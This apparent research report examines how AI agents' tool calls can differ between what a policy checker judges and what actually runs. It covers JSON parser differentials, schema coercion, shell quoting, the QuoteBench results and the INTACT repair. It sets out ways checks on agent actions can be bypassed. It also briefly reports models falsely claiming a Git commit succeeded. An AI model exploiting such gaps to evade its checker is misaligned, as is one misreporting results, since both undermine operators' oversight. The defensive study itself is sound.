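The database Apache CouchDB contained two JSON parsers, one in Erlang and one in JavaScript. Its user records list each person's roles, and ordinary users must not be able to make themselves administrators. If a record listed `roles` twice, CouchDB used the second copy to decide whether to allow the change, as Arch Linux's *CVE-2017-12635 log* explains, and the first to determine the user's actual permissions.

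According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), the difference in how the database's two JSON parsers handled repeated names affected every version. Combined with another flaw, it let ordinary users run shell commands on the server. Apache told everyone to upgrade to version 1.7.1 or 2.1.1. JSON permits both ways of handling a repeated name, so testing either parser alone might have found nothing wrong. Both parsers belonged to the same product, which shows that a single team can introduce a differential without any outside component.

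In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026) reported a more recent case in the Go software development kit (SDK) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The SDK used Go's original JSON package, which ignores letter case in field names. It also treated an old form of the letter s and the kelvin sign as the ordinary letters s and k. The protocol requires exact names, and the Python and TypeScript SDKs enforce them. A policy layer that looked for the exact names could therefore miss a field that the Go program would act on. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* is the US government's entry for the same flaw.

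The developers replaced the parser in version 1.3.1 with one that respects letter case. Three weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026) reported that the new parser ignored a null character at the end of a name. It therefore treated a name with that extra character as a second copy of the original and used the last copy. The library's developers fixed the matching, and version 1.4.1 of the SDK includes the fix. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec reported both flaws.

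The first fix chose the right rule, exact matching, but the new parser didn't fully implement it. A checker can protect itself against both flaws, even if its developers know about neither, by decoding each name and rejecting any that doesn't exactly match one on the tool's list. This catches names with different capitals and names with an extra character.

The checker must parse the whole message strictly. The advisories concern fields such as `method`, which gives the type of request, and `params`, which holds the tool's name and arguments. If the checker is strict only about the arguments, it could still check a different call from the one that runs.

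### Parser tests, then and now

*You Don't Know JSON* recounts how the programmer Nicolas Seriot tested dozens of JSON parsers in 2016 and found that no two behaved identically. Seriot published the tests as JSONTestSuite, which developers can still run. The suite sorts its inputs into those a parser must accept, those it must reject, and those the standard lets it accept or reject. The last group is the most useful for comparing a checker with an executor, since two correct parsers may treat the same input differently. Most of the tests record only whether a parser accepts the input, though a smaller set records the value it returns.

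The original results describe parsers from about ten years ago, so they are a poor guide to any particular parser today, but the general finding has held up better. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that most pairs of the parsers and validators they tested disagreed on some inputs. Stricter defaults such as Go's reduce disagreements for programs that adopt them, but a strict parser can still disagree with a lenient one.

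### A verdict or a new value

After parsing, many components compare the arguments with a schema. JSON Schema is the usual language for this, and the refund tool might declare:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
}
```

*Validation* compares a value with a schema and returns a verdict, valid or invalid. The value stays as it was. *Coercion* converts a value to the type the schema expects and returns the result, such as the number 12 for the text `"12"`. If *S* is the schema and *x* the arguments:

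> validate(*S*, *x*) = valid or invalid
>
> coerce(*S*, *x*) = *x′* or an error

Validation leaves a single set of arguments, *x*, but coercion produces a second, *x′*. Each later component uses one or the other, so whether the agreement condition holds depends on which set the checker evaluated and which the executor received.

Popular validation libraries can also coerce arguments. Pydantic, a Python library, does so by default. It returns a new object and leaves the original arguments unchanged, so a developer can check the new object and then mistakenly pass on the original. Ajv, a JavaScript validator, only validates by default. If the developer turns on its options for coercing types or filling in defaults, Ajv changes the original object during validation. A log entry written before validation and a policy decision made after it can then refer to different values, even though the code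 uses the same variable for both.

Validation checks only parsed values, so it can miss problems in the original text. If the parser discards the first copy of a repeated name, the validator receives an ordinary object with one amount. When a tool takes a text argument that contains JSON, the validator confirms only that the argument is text, and all the choices described above then depend on the tool's own parser. Declaring the argument as an object removes that extra parse.

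### Missing, null and undeclared fields

Suppose the shop makes the amount optional, and the tool pays the full price of the order if the amount is missing. The checker denies amounts above 100. If a customer's order cost $240 and the model leaves out the amount, the checker allows the call because there is no amount to compare with the limit, and the executor pays $240.

JSON Schema's `default` keyword doesn't solve this, because it only documents a value and validators don't have to insert it. Ajv inserts defaults only when the developer enables this. Pydantic inserts them automatically, but takes the values from the program's code. If the developer changes the default in the code from 25 to 250 and the gateway still has the old schema, the gateway fills in 25 for the checker while the tool uses 250. The component that fills in defaults should run before the checker, and the executor should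 receive the completed call. If the shop can't arrange that, it can make every field required.

A field can also be present with the value `null`, and programmers often assume that this means the same as leaving it out. Suppose each component below has a default of 25 for the amount:

| Component | Amount is missing | Amount is `null` |
|---|---|---|
| Python, reading a dictionary with a default | 25 | `None` |
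| JavaScript, with a default parameter | 25 | `null` |
| Pydantic, whole-number field | 25 | Error |
| Ajv, with defaults and coercion on | 25 | 0 |
| Go, original package, with 25 set before decoding | 25 | 25 |
| Go v2, with 25 set before decoding | 25 | 0 |

All six handle a missing amount the same way, but they differ on `null`. The two Go results differ because the original package leaves an existing number unchanged when it decodes `null`, whereas v2 resets it to zero (Go, 2023). The effect of `null` on a rule can also depend on the language. In JavaScript, `null > 100` is false, so a rule that denies large amounts doesn't fire. The same comparison in Python raises an error, which a careful checker treats as a denial.

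Null values are common in ordinary tool calls. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, requires every field to be present, so developers declare optional fields as nullable, and the model writes `null` instead of omitting them. For each optional field, a team should choose either `null` or omission and have the checker reject the other.

One component may use an undeclared field that another ignores. JSON Schema accepts undeclared fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. Go and pydantic ignore them by default, while Ajv leaves them in the object, so a checker might ignore a `currency` field that the executor uses.

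Bray recommends that protocols tell receivers to ignore names they don't recognise, because designers can then add fields without breaking old software. Bray considers the stricter alternative generally brittle but sometimes necessary. Ignoring unknown names is good advice for two programs that exchange messages, because a field the receiver ignores has no effect, but when a checker ignores a field, another program may still act on it.

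The checker can still tolerate unknown fields if it removes them before forwarding the call. A new field then has no effect until someone adds it to the checker's schema, which is inconvenient but safe. Rejecting the call lets the developers find out sooner. The checker must not ignore the field and forward the original text.

### Text into numbers and true or false

Some model formats require coercion. In the XML-like formats, every argument is plain text, so something has to turn the characters `10` into a number. Usually the inference server does this using the tool's schema. Other models mistakenly put numbers in quotation marks, and rejecting all those calls would make the agent less useful.

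Libraries agree on the simple cases and differ on the rest:

| Argument | Pydantic, default | Ajv, default | Ajv with coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"12"` for a whole number | 12 | Invalid | 12 |
| `"false"` for true or false | False | Invalid | False |
| `"no"` for true or false | False | Invalid | Invalid |
| `null` for true or false | Error | Invalid | False |

Hand-written conversion code can cause further mismatches. Suppose the refund tool has a `dry_run` field that makes it report what it would pay without paying, and the policy allows dry runs of any amount. The model sends `"dry_run": "false"`, a string rather than a boolean. A checker that uses Python's `bool()` converts this to true, because Python treats any non-empty string as true, so it allows a $1,000 refund as a dry run. If the executor uses pydantic, it converts the same string to false and pays the refund.

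A model can cause this without an attacker, just by putting quotation marks around a word. For a field that loosens a rule, the checker should accept only the boolean `true` and treat anything else as a reason to deny. By contrast, no single reading of a field like `amount` is always the cautious one, because a wrong conversion may be too high or too low.

Number conversion can also produce different values from the same text. JavaScript code commonly converts text to a number with `parseInt` or `Number`. `parseInt` stops at the first character that can't belong to a whole number, while `Number` reads the entire text, including an exponent, so `parseInt("1e3")` returns 1 and `Number("1e3")` returns 1,000. A team can avoid the difference by checking the text before conversion and rejecting anything outside a specified format, such as digits with no leading zero.

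### Schemas with several versions

JSON Schema has gone through several drafts, and the same schema can mean different things under two of them. Suppose a developer defines a general type for dollar amounts and adds the limit where the refund tool uses it:

```
"amount": {"$ref": "#/$defs/dollars", "maximum": 100}
```

The `$ref` keyword points to a definition elsewhere in the schema. Under Draft 7, a validator ignores everything written next to `$ref`, so the limit disappears and 1,000 is valid. From the 2019-09 draft onwards, both parts apply and 1,000 is invalid. Wrapping the two parts in an `allOf` list makes the limit apply under either draft:

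```
"amount": {"allOf": [{"$ref": "#/$defs/dollars"}, {"maximum": 100}]}
```

JSON Schema's definition of an integer also changed after Draft 4, which required a number written without a fraction and so excluded `10.0`. Later drafts accept any number whose fractional part is zero. The difference usually leads to a rejection rather than a wrong payment, as when Go refuses `10.0` for an integer field.

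New keywords are a greater risk, because validators traditionally ignore keywords they don't recognize. The 2019-09 draft introduced `unevaluatedProperties`, which can forbid undeclared fields in schemas built from several parts. An older validator ignores it and accepts those fields. Ajv's strict mode, which is on by default, rejects a schema that contains an unknown keyword, and a checker should do the same.

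A tool's schema can name its draft in a `$schema` field. If it doesn't, the current revision of the Model Context Protocol makes 2020-12 the default, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note. Software that follows the revision will use that default, but a gateway may have an older validator or one with a different default. Stating the draft in every schema is easy and shows which one the schema assumes.

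Even validators for the same draft can differ because of bugs. The Bowtie project runs the official JSON Schema tests against validators in many programming languages and publishes the results for each draft, so a team can see which tests its two validators fail. The tests check only whether a validator accepts or rejects an input, so they don't cover how it coerces values or fills in defaults.

### The refund limit, before and after coercion

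The order in which a system checks and coerces determines what its limit covers. Suppose the shop expresses its $100 limit as a separate schema rule that says nothing about types:

```
{"properties": {"amount": {"maximum": 100}}}
```

In JSON Schema, `maximum` applies only to numbers. If the model sends the text `"1000"`, the rule has nothing to say and the value is valid. An executor that coerces its arguments then pays $1,000. The designs below differ in where conversion happens and in what the executor receives:

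| Design | Amount sent | Checker judges | Executor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check without a type rule, then coerce | `"1000"` | Text, so it allows | $1,000 |
| Check with a type rule, then coerce | `"1000"` | Text, so it denies | Nothing |
| Coerce, check, forward the result | `"1000"` | 1,000, so it denies | Nothing |
| Coerce with `parseInt`, check, forward the original to an executor that uses `Number` | `"1e3"` | 1, so it allows | $1,000 |
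| Coerce with `parseInt`, check, forward the result | `"1e3"` | 1, so it allows | $1 |

Adding a type rule makes the first design safe in this example, but it also denies `"10"`, a legitimate refund. Coercing the value before the check allows that refund, provided the executor receives the converted value. In the final design, the shop may pay less than the amount in the model's tool call, but it pays the amount the checker approved.

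The general condition is short. Let *P* be the set of values the policy permits and *c* the executor's conversion. If the checker judges *x* and the executor then converts it, the limit holds only if:

> For every *x* in *P* that the executor accepts, *c*(*x*) is also in *P*.

Without a type rule, *P* contains the text `"1000"`, but *c* converts it to a value outside *P*. Conversion can break the condition for numbers too. If the policy requires an amount strictly below 100 and the executor rounds to whole dollars, an amount of 99.60 passes the check, but the shop pays $100.

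If the checker's side converts *x* to *x′*, judges *x′* and forwards it, the policy covers the payment as long as the executor leaves *x′* alone:

> For every *x′* that the checker allows, *c*(*x′*) = *x′*.

Most type conversions meet this condition, since converting the number 10 to a number changes nothing, but unit conversions do not. Suppose the checker's side converts $10 to 1,000 cents, compares that with the limit of 10,000 cents, and forwards 1,000. If the executor still treats the value as dollars, it converts it again to 100,000 cents and pays $1,000. A field name that includes the unit, such as `amount_cents`, makes this mistake less likely, and a schema that accepts only that name rejects a leftover `amount`.

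A team often can't change the executor, for instance when another company runs the tool. It can still leave the executor nothing to convert by rejecting any call with a field that is missing, null, undeclared or not of the exact type required. This rejects some legitimate calls unless the scaffold repairs them first. It also doesn't help if the executor gets the model's original text, because when a field name is repeated, the executor's parser may keep a different copy than the checker's did. The scaffold therefore has to write out the checked values again, preferably in a canonical form, which allows only one way to write each value.

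## How quoting and escaping change a command on its way to the program

Turning checked values back into text is harder when the executor runs a shell command, because the text may pass through several shells or wrappers that each treat some characters as instructions. Quotes and backslashes prevent this, but a shell removes them after processing them. A command quoted correctly for one shell can therefore be wrong when a second shell parses it.

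### Command strings and argument vectors

On Linux, a program starts with an argument vector, which Ubuntu's manual describes as an array of strings passed to the new program. If the refund program also accepts a note, its vector might be:

```
refund-cli
--order
A17
--note
late parcel
```

The last string contains a space, but this causes no trouble because the strings are already separate. A *command string* is one piece of text that a shell has to divide:

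```
refund-cli --order A17 --note late parcel
```

The shell splits this text at every space, so the program gets six strings instead of five, and the note is just "late". Quotation marks around the note would keep it as one string.

A scaffold that already holds the values as separate fields can skip the shell and give the operating system the vector directly. In Python:

```
subprocess.run(["refund-cli", "--order", order_id, "--note", note])
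```

No character in the note can now end the argument or start another command. The program still interprets the strings it receives, so it may mistake a note that begins with a hyphen for an option. With many programs, the caller can avoid this by joining the option name and value into one string, such as `--note=-5 percent`.

Windows gives each new program a single string. Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way*, a developer article from 2011, explains that the calling program joins the arguments into a command line and the new program splits it again. Each program may split the line by its own rules, but most follow one convention. Double quotes surround an argument that contains spaces, and a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the argument. A folder path that ends in a backslash can then go wrong:

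```
list-files "C:\shop files\" A17
```

The program reads the final backslash and quotation mark as a literal quotation mark, so it receives one argument, `C:\shop files" A17`, instead of two. Doubling the final backslash fixes this.

The Windows command shell, `cmd.exe`, doesn't treat a backslash before a quotation mark as an escape. It may therefore end a quoted passage before the program does, and act on characters that the caller meant as data. Microsoft recommends encoding each argument by the usual convention, then putting a caret before every special character only if the text will pass through `cmd.exe` rather than directly to the program.

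### What a shell does with the text

The Open Group (2024), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, sets out the order in which a shell works. The shell divides its input into words and operators, groups them into commands, expands the words, sets up any redirection to files, and runs the result. Bash, the most familiar of these shells, expands words in the following order, according to GNU's *Shell Expansions*:

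1. Brace expansion turns `{a,b}` into two words.
2. Working from left to right, Bash replaces `~` with the home folder, `$name` with a variable's value, `$((2+3))` with 5, and `$(date)` with the output of the `date` command.
3. Word splitting divides the unquoted results of step 2, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks.
4. Filename expansion replaces a pattern such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
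5. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks and backslashes that did the quoting.

Suppose a variable called `note` contains `late parcel`. If the command contains `--note $note`, Bash inserts the value in step 2 and splits it in step 3, so the program receives `late` and `parcel` as separate arguments. Adding quotation marks to the value doesn't prevent the split, and because step 5 removes only the marks in the original command, the program would receive `"late` and `parcel"`. The quotation marks have to go around the variable in the command, as in `--note "$note"`.

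Because of filename expansion, the same command string can produce different argument vectors in different folders. By default, Bash passes the `5*` in `--note 5*` unchanged if no file name in the current folder starts with 5. Otherwise, it replaces `5*` with the matching names.

Quoting controls which of these steps apply. GNU's *Quoting* lists four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it protects | What remains special |
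|---|---|---|
| Backslash outside quotes | The next character | A backslash before a line break removes both |
| Single quotes | Everything up to the next single quote | Nothing, so a single quote cannot appear inside |
| Double quotes | Spaces, `*`, single quotes and most other characters | `$`, the backquote, some backslashes and sometimes `!` |
| `$'...'` | Everything except backslash sequences | Sequences such as `\n` for a line break |

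According to GNU's *Double Quotes*, Bash removes a backslash inside double quotes only if the next character is `$`, a backquote, a double quote, another backslash or a line break. Both `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` therefore produce the same three characters, `a\b`.

The exclamation mark matters only when *history expansion* is on, as it normally is in interactive Bash sessions. This feature replaces `!x` with the most recent command that began with `x`. Inside double quotes, a backslash before the exclamation mark prevents the replacement, but Bash keeps the backslash in the text. A scaffold that sends commands to an interactive session should turn history expansion off.

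### One command through a second shell

Software often inserts a command into another command, for example to run it on a remote machine or in a container. Call the model's command *R*. Suppose it is a harmless line that prints a message:

```
echo "Paid A17" '$10'
```

Run directly, it prints `Paid A17 $10`. The double quotes keep the first two words together, and the single quotes stop the shell from treating `$1` as a variable. Now suppose a wrapper pastes *R* unchanged into `bash -c "R"`:

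```
bash -c "echo "Paid A17" '$10'"
```

A shell has to parse this line before it can start the second one. After `bash` and `-c`, it reads the characters as follows:

| Characters | How the outer shell reads them | Text they produce |
|---|---|---|
| `"` | Opens double quotes | None |
| `echo` and a space | Quoted text | `echo` and a space |
| `"` | Closes the quotes, although *R* used it to open them | None |
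| `Paid` | Unquoted text in the same word | `Paid` |
| A space | Ends the word | None |
| `A17` | Starts a new word | `A17` |
| `"` | Opens double quotes, although *R* used it to close them | None |
| A space and `'` | Ordinary characters inside double quotes | A space and `'` |
| `$1` | The shell's first argument, which is empty here | None |
| `0'` | Ordinary characters | `0'` |
| `"` | Closes the quotes | None |

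The inner shell starts with this argument vector:

```
bash
-c
echo Paid
A17 '0'
```

The shell runs the string after `-c` and uses the last string only as its own name. It prints `Paid` without the order number or the amount, and reports success.

A partial repair can be worse than none. If the wrapper puts backslashes before the double quotes in *R* but forgets the dollar sign, the inner shell receives `echo "Paid A17" '0'` and prints `Paid A17 0`. The single quotes in *R* can't protect `$10`, because the outer shell sees them inside double quotes, where they have no special meaning. The result looks complete but gives the wrong amount. The correct line escapes both kinds of character:

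```
bash -c "echo \"Paid A17\" '\$10'"
```

Backslashes and backquotes in *R* would also need escaping. Each further layer requires another round of escaping, so one literal backslash is written as two to pass through one double-quoted layer and as four to pass through two.

If the wrapper itself runs on the same Linux machine, it can avoid the outer shell by passing *R* as a separate string:

```
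subprocess.run(["bash", "-c", R])
```

This also uses `bash -c`, but no shell parses *R* before the one meant to run it.

### What one added shell does to correct commands

*QuoteBench* measured how often this kind of wrapper breaks commands that models write. Its 56 tasks cover 14 kinds of operation, such as writing exact text to a file, searching for a pattern and recording a Git commit. Each kind has one ordinary version and three with awkward characters. A model replies with a single Bash command, and a program checks the files, arguments or Git history, accepting any command that produces the right result.

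The experiment varied the model's instructions and how the command ran. One set of instructions said that Bash would receive the reply unchanged as the argument to `bash -c`. The other differed by one sentence, which said that software would paste the reply in place of R in `bash -c "R"` but gave no advice on quoting. The researchers stored each reply and ran it both directly and through the extra shell, so the extra shell must have caused any difference between the two runs.

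The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by eight models in July 2026:

| Model | Not told, run directly | Not told, extra shell | Told, extra shell | Told, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Opus-5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
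| Opus-4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

The extra shell lowered the models' scores by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points when they didn't know about it. Of 415 commands that worked when run directly, only 123 still worked through the extra shell. Even on ordinary tasks, scores fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models use double quotes and dollar signs in everyday commands.

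Telling the models about the extra shell recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points for six of them and none for the other two. With that information, three models passed all 56 tasks through the shell at their best settings. But the six that improved did much worse when their new commands ran directly, because the commands contained escapes meant for the extra shell.

The description also has to name the right kind of quotes. When the instructions described a wrapper with single quotes, GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 tasks when its commands ran through that wrapper, but only 10 when they ran through one with double quotes. Telling the model about the wrapper is therefore an unreliable fix for a scaffold that launches commands differently across machines or versions.

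The researchers tested two fixes for the wrapper. One escaped each reply correctly before inserting it, and the other ran each reply from a temporary script. Both gave the same result as direct execution for all 448 combinations of model and task, so commands that were already wrong stayed wrong.

The test wrapper was artificial, but sending the same replies through a real remote login with `ssh` gave identical losses for seven models and a difference of one task for the eighth. Pasting replies into a JSON string without escaping them caused similar losses of 51.8 to 66.1 points among six models. Using a standard JSON serializer instead caused no losses.

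Checking only the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, would have missed many wrong results. In a separate part of *QuoteBench* that compared plain replies with structured tool calls, without the extra shell, 23.4% to 47.0% of failed runs ended with code zero, which normally means success. The percentage depended on the reply format and the operating system's utilities. To know whether a command worked, a scaffold has to inspect the file or record that the command was supposed to change.

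Replacing the shell with structured operations prevents quoting errors, but the model can still supply the wrong string. In a small trial on 18 tasks, two models passed 25 of 36 attempts with typed operations and 35 of 36 with plain Bash. They often copied the markers around the requested text into the value.

These scores don't show how common such wrappers are. The researchers designed the tasks around known quoting failures, and an agent on a real task could notice an error and try again.

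### Recording what each hop receives

To find out how often real commands change, Yang and colleagues define *intent-execution correspondence* as a match between the action that runs and the action that the emitted call denotes under the tool's contract. The contract is the set of shell or argument rules that the tool's description gives the model.

"Intent" here means the call the model wrote, regardless of what the user wanted. If the model writes a command that is wrong for its shell and the path delivers it unchanged, the path still corresponds to the intent. This definition separates the model's mistakes from errors introduced by the software around it.

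A command's action includes the program, its ordered arguments, operators such as pipes, the working directory, the relevant environment variables and the standard input. A structured tool call's action is its set of argument values. Let *a* be the action the emitted call denotes, and *r<sub>i</sub>* the action the receiver at hop *i* parses. The path corresponds when *r<sub>i</sub>* = *a* at every hop. Otherwise, the *first divergence* is the smallest *i* where *r<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *a*.

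Each of the five hops on a shell command's path can introduce its own faults:

| Hop | What happens there | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The scaffold writes out the call's arguments | It escapes a string incorrectly |
| Host wrapper | Launching code passes the command to a shell | It merges pairs of backslashes |
| Shell parse | The shell divides and expands the command | `cmd.exe` stops at the first line break |
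| Process interface | The shell starts a program with its arguments | PowerShell 5.1 loses quotation marks |
| Target parser | The program interprets its arguments | It reads a value as an option |

Yang and colleagues used *witnesses* instead of rerunning old commands, which would be unsafe and might give results that depend on files that have since changed. A witness keeps the original launch method but replaces the part that would execute the command with one that reports what it received.

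The environment variable `BASH_ENV` names a file that Bash runs before the command. The witness uses this file to record the command string after it has passed through the wrapper, and the command never runs. For PowerShell, the witness parses the script without executing it. To test the process interface, a small program replaces the real one and records the argument vector it receives. For structured tools, the witness records the values that the tool's function receives.

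The researchers then compared the parsed actions, because different text can mean the same thing. For example, Bash produces the same word from `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"`, but a string comparison would report a change. They used the receiver's own parser to compare the words and operators in Bash, the parse tree in PowerShell, and the argument vector at the process interface. This method matched the human labels in all 115 sampled cases. String comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs that had the same effect.

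They also introduced 168 faults at known hops. Thirty of these faults changed what the program received, and the method identified the correct hop each time. It reported no change for the other 138. The method applies differential testing, which compares two programs on the same input, to a single path.

### Windows and Linux

Yang and colleagues collected 47,828 Windows calls from 261 sessions that six developers at the company ran over 11 weeks. A Bash call counted as *exposed* if it contained a pair of backslashes, at least 1,000 characters, or a *heredoc*, a block of text written directly into a command. A PowerShell call was exposed if it started an external program with a fixed argument that was empty or contained a double quote, a backslash or white space. No unexposed Bash call changed when the researchers replayed it.

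| System and launch | Calls examined | Calls changed |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool | 7,491 exposed | 902 (12.0%) |
| Windows, Claude Code through PowerShell | 2,407 exposed | 125 (5.2%) |
| Windows, Codex through PowerShell | 2,084 exposed | 172 (8.3%) |
| Linux, nine developers | 4,012 of all kinds | 0 |
| Linux, separate Codex sessions | 161,214 of all kinds | 0 |

The wrapper in Claude Code's Bash tool merged backslashes or cut commands short. It changed 67.0% of the calls with a pair of backslashes and every call of at least 8,000 characters. Of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran before the researchers installed their repair, 535 (80.7%) went wrong silently. All 11 calls that the wrapper cut short failed with an error.

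The PowerShell faults occurred later, when PowerShell 5.1 started an external program. Of the 297 changed calls, 196 lost a double quote inside a value, and 127 reached the program with a different number of arguments. This can happen because Windows passes arguments to a program as a single command line, so PowerShell has to join them with exactly the quotes and backslashes that the program needs to split them again.

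The 12.0% figure is conservative for these recordings because the replay used the shortest wrapper that Claude Code generates. Longer wrappers in some sessions cut commands that the short one delivered intact. But the rate may not apply to other users. In Windows sessions from two developers outside the company, only 7 of 657 exposed calls changed, all silently.

The Linux calls arrived intact because both tools passed the command to Bash as one argument, but Linux alone doesn't guarantee this. Yang and colleagues tested other launch methods on collections of commands and found these changes:

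| How the software handles the command on Linux | Changed silently | Changed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Passes it to Bash as one argument | 0 | 0 |
| Types it into an interactive Bash session | 4 | 3 |
| Splits it and rejoins it with semicolons | 12 | 1 |
| Escapes some characters before Bash reads it | 29 | 5 |
| Sends Bash code to another shell, dash | 45 | 27 |

Typing into an interactive session also caused problems in public benchmark runs, because tabs triggered automatic completion and exclamation marks triggered history expansion. Of 245 batches of keystrokes that contained one of these hazards, 186 changed on replay.

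A change that produces an error can also mislead the agent. Bash or Python reported 426 parse errors in the company's recordings, and the researchers attributed 306 of them to the command's path to the program. In those 306 cases, the agent had written a valid command, but the error message described a fault in it. The natural response is to rewrite the command, which can introduce a real mistake.

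In a controlled test, 13 models tried to save a Git commit whose message contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but launching it through PowerShell corrupted it. Only one of 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with the model wrongly saying it had succeeded.

### What a policy checker would have judged

Neither *QuoteBench* nor Yang and colleagues tested a policy checker. But whenever a call changed on its way to the program, a checker that read the emitted call would have evaluated an action that did not run. This would include the 535 silent failures in the company's recordings.

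It is unknown how many of those changes would have broken a policy. Merging two backslashes in a search pattern might only change which lines the search finds, but in a command that deletes files, it might change which files are deleted. The rates measure how often the agreement condition would fail for such a checker, not how often a policy would be violated.

Inspecting the emitted command more closely is unlikely to reveal the problem. *QuoteBench* ran ShellCheck, a tool that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, on the commands that failed only in the extra shell. ShellCheck flagged 34.6% of them, and 11.4% of the commands that survived the extra shell. Most of the damaged commands were correct as written, so a checker would need to know how the scaffold launches them. Verifiers such as *CARE* (2026) address a separate problem, which is deciding whether a shell command is safe to allow.

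Intent-execution correspondence alone doesn't ensure that the checker and the executor agree, because a command can reach the program as intended while the checker parses it by the wrong shell's rules. They agree if the checker reads the command as *a* and every hop also receives *a*. A defender therefore needs evidence about both the checker's parser and the launch.

### Passing the text around a faulty hop

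Yang and colleagues built a repair called INTACT. Once a witness has identified the hop that changes a call, INTACT sends the text through a channel the hop doesn't parse. If no such channel can carry the call, INTACT refuses to run it and tells the agent why.

Adding more quotes often only moves the problem to the next parser. Quoting every argument again repaired just 3 of the 30 changes that the researchers had introduced deliberately. INTACT chooses a method for each launch:

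- For Claude Code's Bash tool, it saves the command to a file and has the wrapper tell Bash to run that file in the same session. This keeps the working folder and the environment variables unchanged.
- For a PowerShell launch that appends the command to a longer line, it encodes the script in letters, digits and a few symbols, none of which are quotes, spaces or backslashes. PowerShell decodes the script after the wrapper has passed it on.
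- For external programs under PowerShell 5.1, no unparsed channel is available, so INTACT writes each fixed argument according to the exact rules the program uses to read it.
- For an interactive Bash session, it turns off history expansion and automatic completion before typing the command.
- For `cmd.exe`, which stops at the first line break, it refuses any command with several lines.

A fault at one hop can hide another. In the PowerShell launch that appends the command, faults along the path caused 69 test failures. Repairing only the process interface fixed none of them, repairing only the wrapper fixed 31, and repairing both fixed all 69. A team should therefore rerun its witnesses after each repair.

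To test INTACT, the researchers selected 173 pairs of tasks that were identical except for one piece of text. In each pair, the safe version had passed, the awkward version had failed, and a call had changed on the way. With the agent's actions held fixed, INTACT made the awkward version pass in 137 pairs, or 79.2%. Many of the remaining failures came from mistakes in actions that no hop had changed, or from agents that had given up after a misleading error. As a control, the researchers also tried INTACT on 187 failures in which no call had changed, and it fixed none.

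Telling the agent about the fault helped much less. The researchers showed models both the command they had sent and the one that arrived, but the two Qwen2.5 models did not improve significantly. When the instructions described the launch in advance, one model's score on a set of paired tasks fell from 50 to 36. In *QuoteBench*, too, the weakest models gained nothing from disclosure. Stronger models might adapt better, but fixing the launch works whichever model writes the command.

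In the company's sessions, INTACT's add-on for Claude Code rerouted 3,577 calls, including 227 that would otherwise have been altered on the way to the program. None of the rerouted calls that ran were altered, and the typical delay was 4 milliseconds.

The repair also affects where a policy checker belongs, because INTACT replaces a long command with a short statement that tells Bash to run a file. A checker that receives only this statement can't evaluate the commands in the file, and a rule that allows the statement would allow any contents. Yang and colleagues therefore say that permission rules must still apply to the original call, as they do in the team's add-on for Claude Code. The scaffold also has to keep the file from changing between the check and when Bash reads it.

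## Judging a shell command before it runs

A policy checker that receives the agent's original command still has to work out what the command will do. Unlike a typed refund call, a shell command is a small program, and its text may not name the files it changes or settle which program it starts. Developers have tried several ways to judge such commands, and each rests on a different assumption:

| Method | What the checker evaluates | What has to be true |
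|---|---|---|
| Match text | The characters of the command | Every command that fits a pattern does what the pattern's author expected |
| Split into words and match prefixes | A list of words | The shell would produce the same words, and the first few determine what the program does |
| Parse to a syntax tree and refuse unlisted constructs | The simple commands in the tree | The checker's parser and the shell agree on the constructs that remain |
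| Replace the shell with typed tools | A tool's name and arguments | Each tool does what its description states, and the agent has no other way to act |
| Observe effects | What the command did in isolation | The observer detects every effect that matters and interprets it correctly |

### What the text leaves open

Suppose an agent proposes this command:

```
report $month *.csv
```

Its action depends on several things outside the text:

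| Part of the command | What determines it |
|---|---|
| `report` | Aliases, functions and built-in commands, then the folders in the search path |
| `$month` | The variable's value when the shell reaches it |
| `*.csv` | The files in the current folder at that moment |
| The resulting words | The program's own rules for reading options |

An alias is a text replacement that the shell makes before it parses the rest of the command. The search path is the list of folders where the shell looks for programs, so `report` can start different programs on two machines. If the file pattern `*.csv` matches a file whose name begins with a hyphen, the program may read the name as an option. Writing `./*.csv` avoids this, because every name then begins with a dot.

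Misunderstanding how the shell will expand a command can cause damage even without an attacker. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) cites a script from the game service Steam that wiped users' hard drives because its programmers had made this mistake.

### Rules about text and words

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, can match a command by its opening text or by a regular expression. According to Google's *Policy engine*, the agent writes the tool's arguments as a JSON string and tests the regular expression against that string. The string contains JSON escapes that Bash never receives, so a regular expression with a quotation mark has to include the backslash that JSON puts before it.

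The same rules also apply to two shells. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the agent runs commands with PowerShell on Windows and with `bash -c` elsewhere. A pattern that matches one action in Bash may match a different one in PowerShell, so a team should test its rules on each system it uses.

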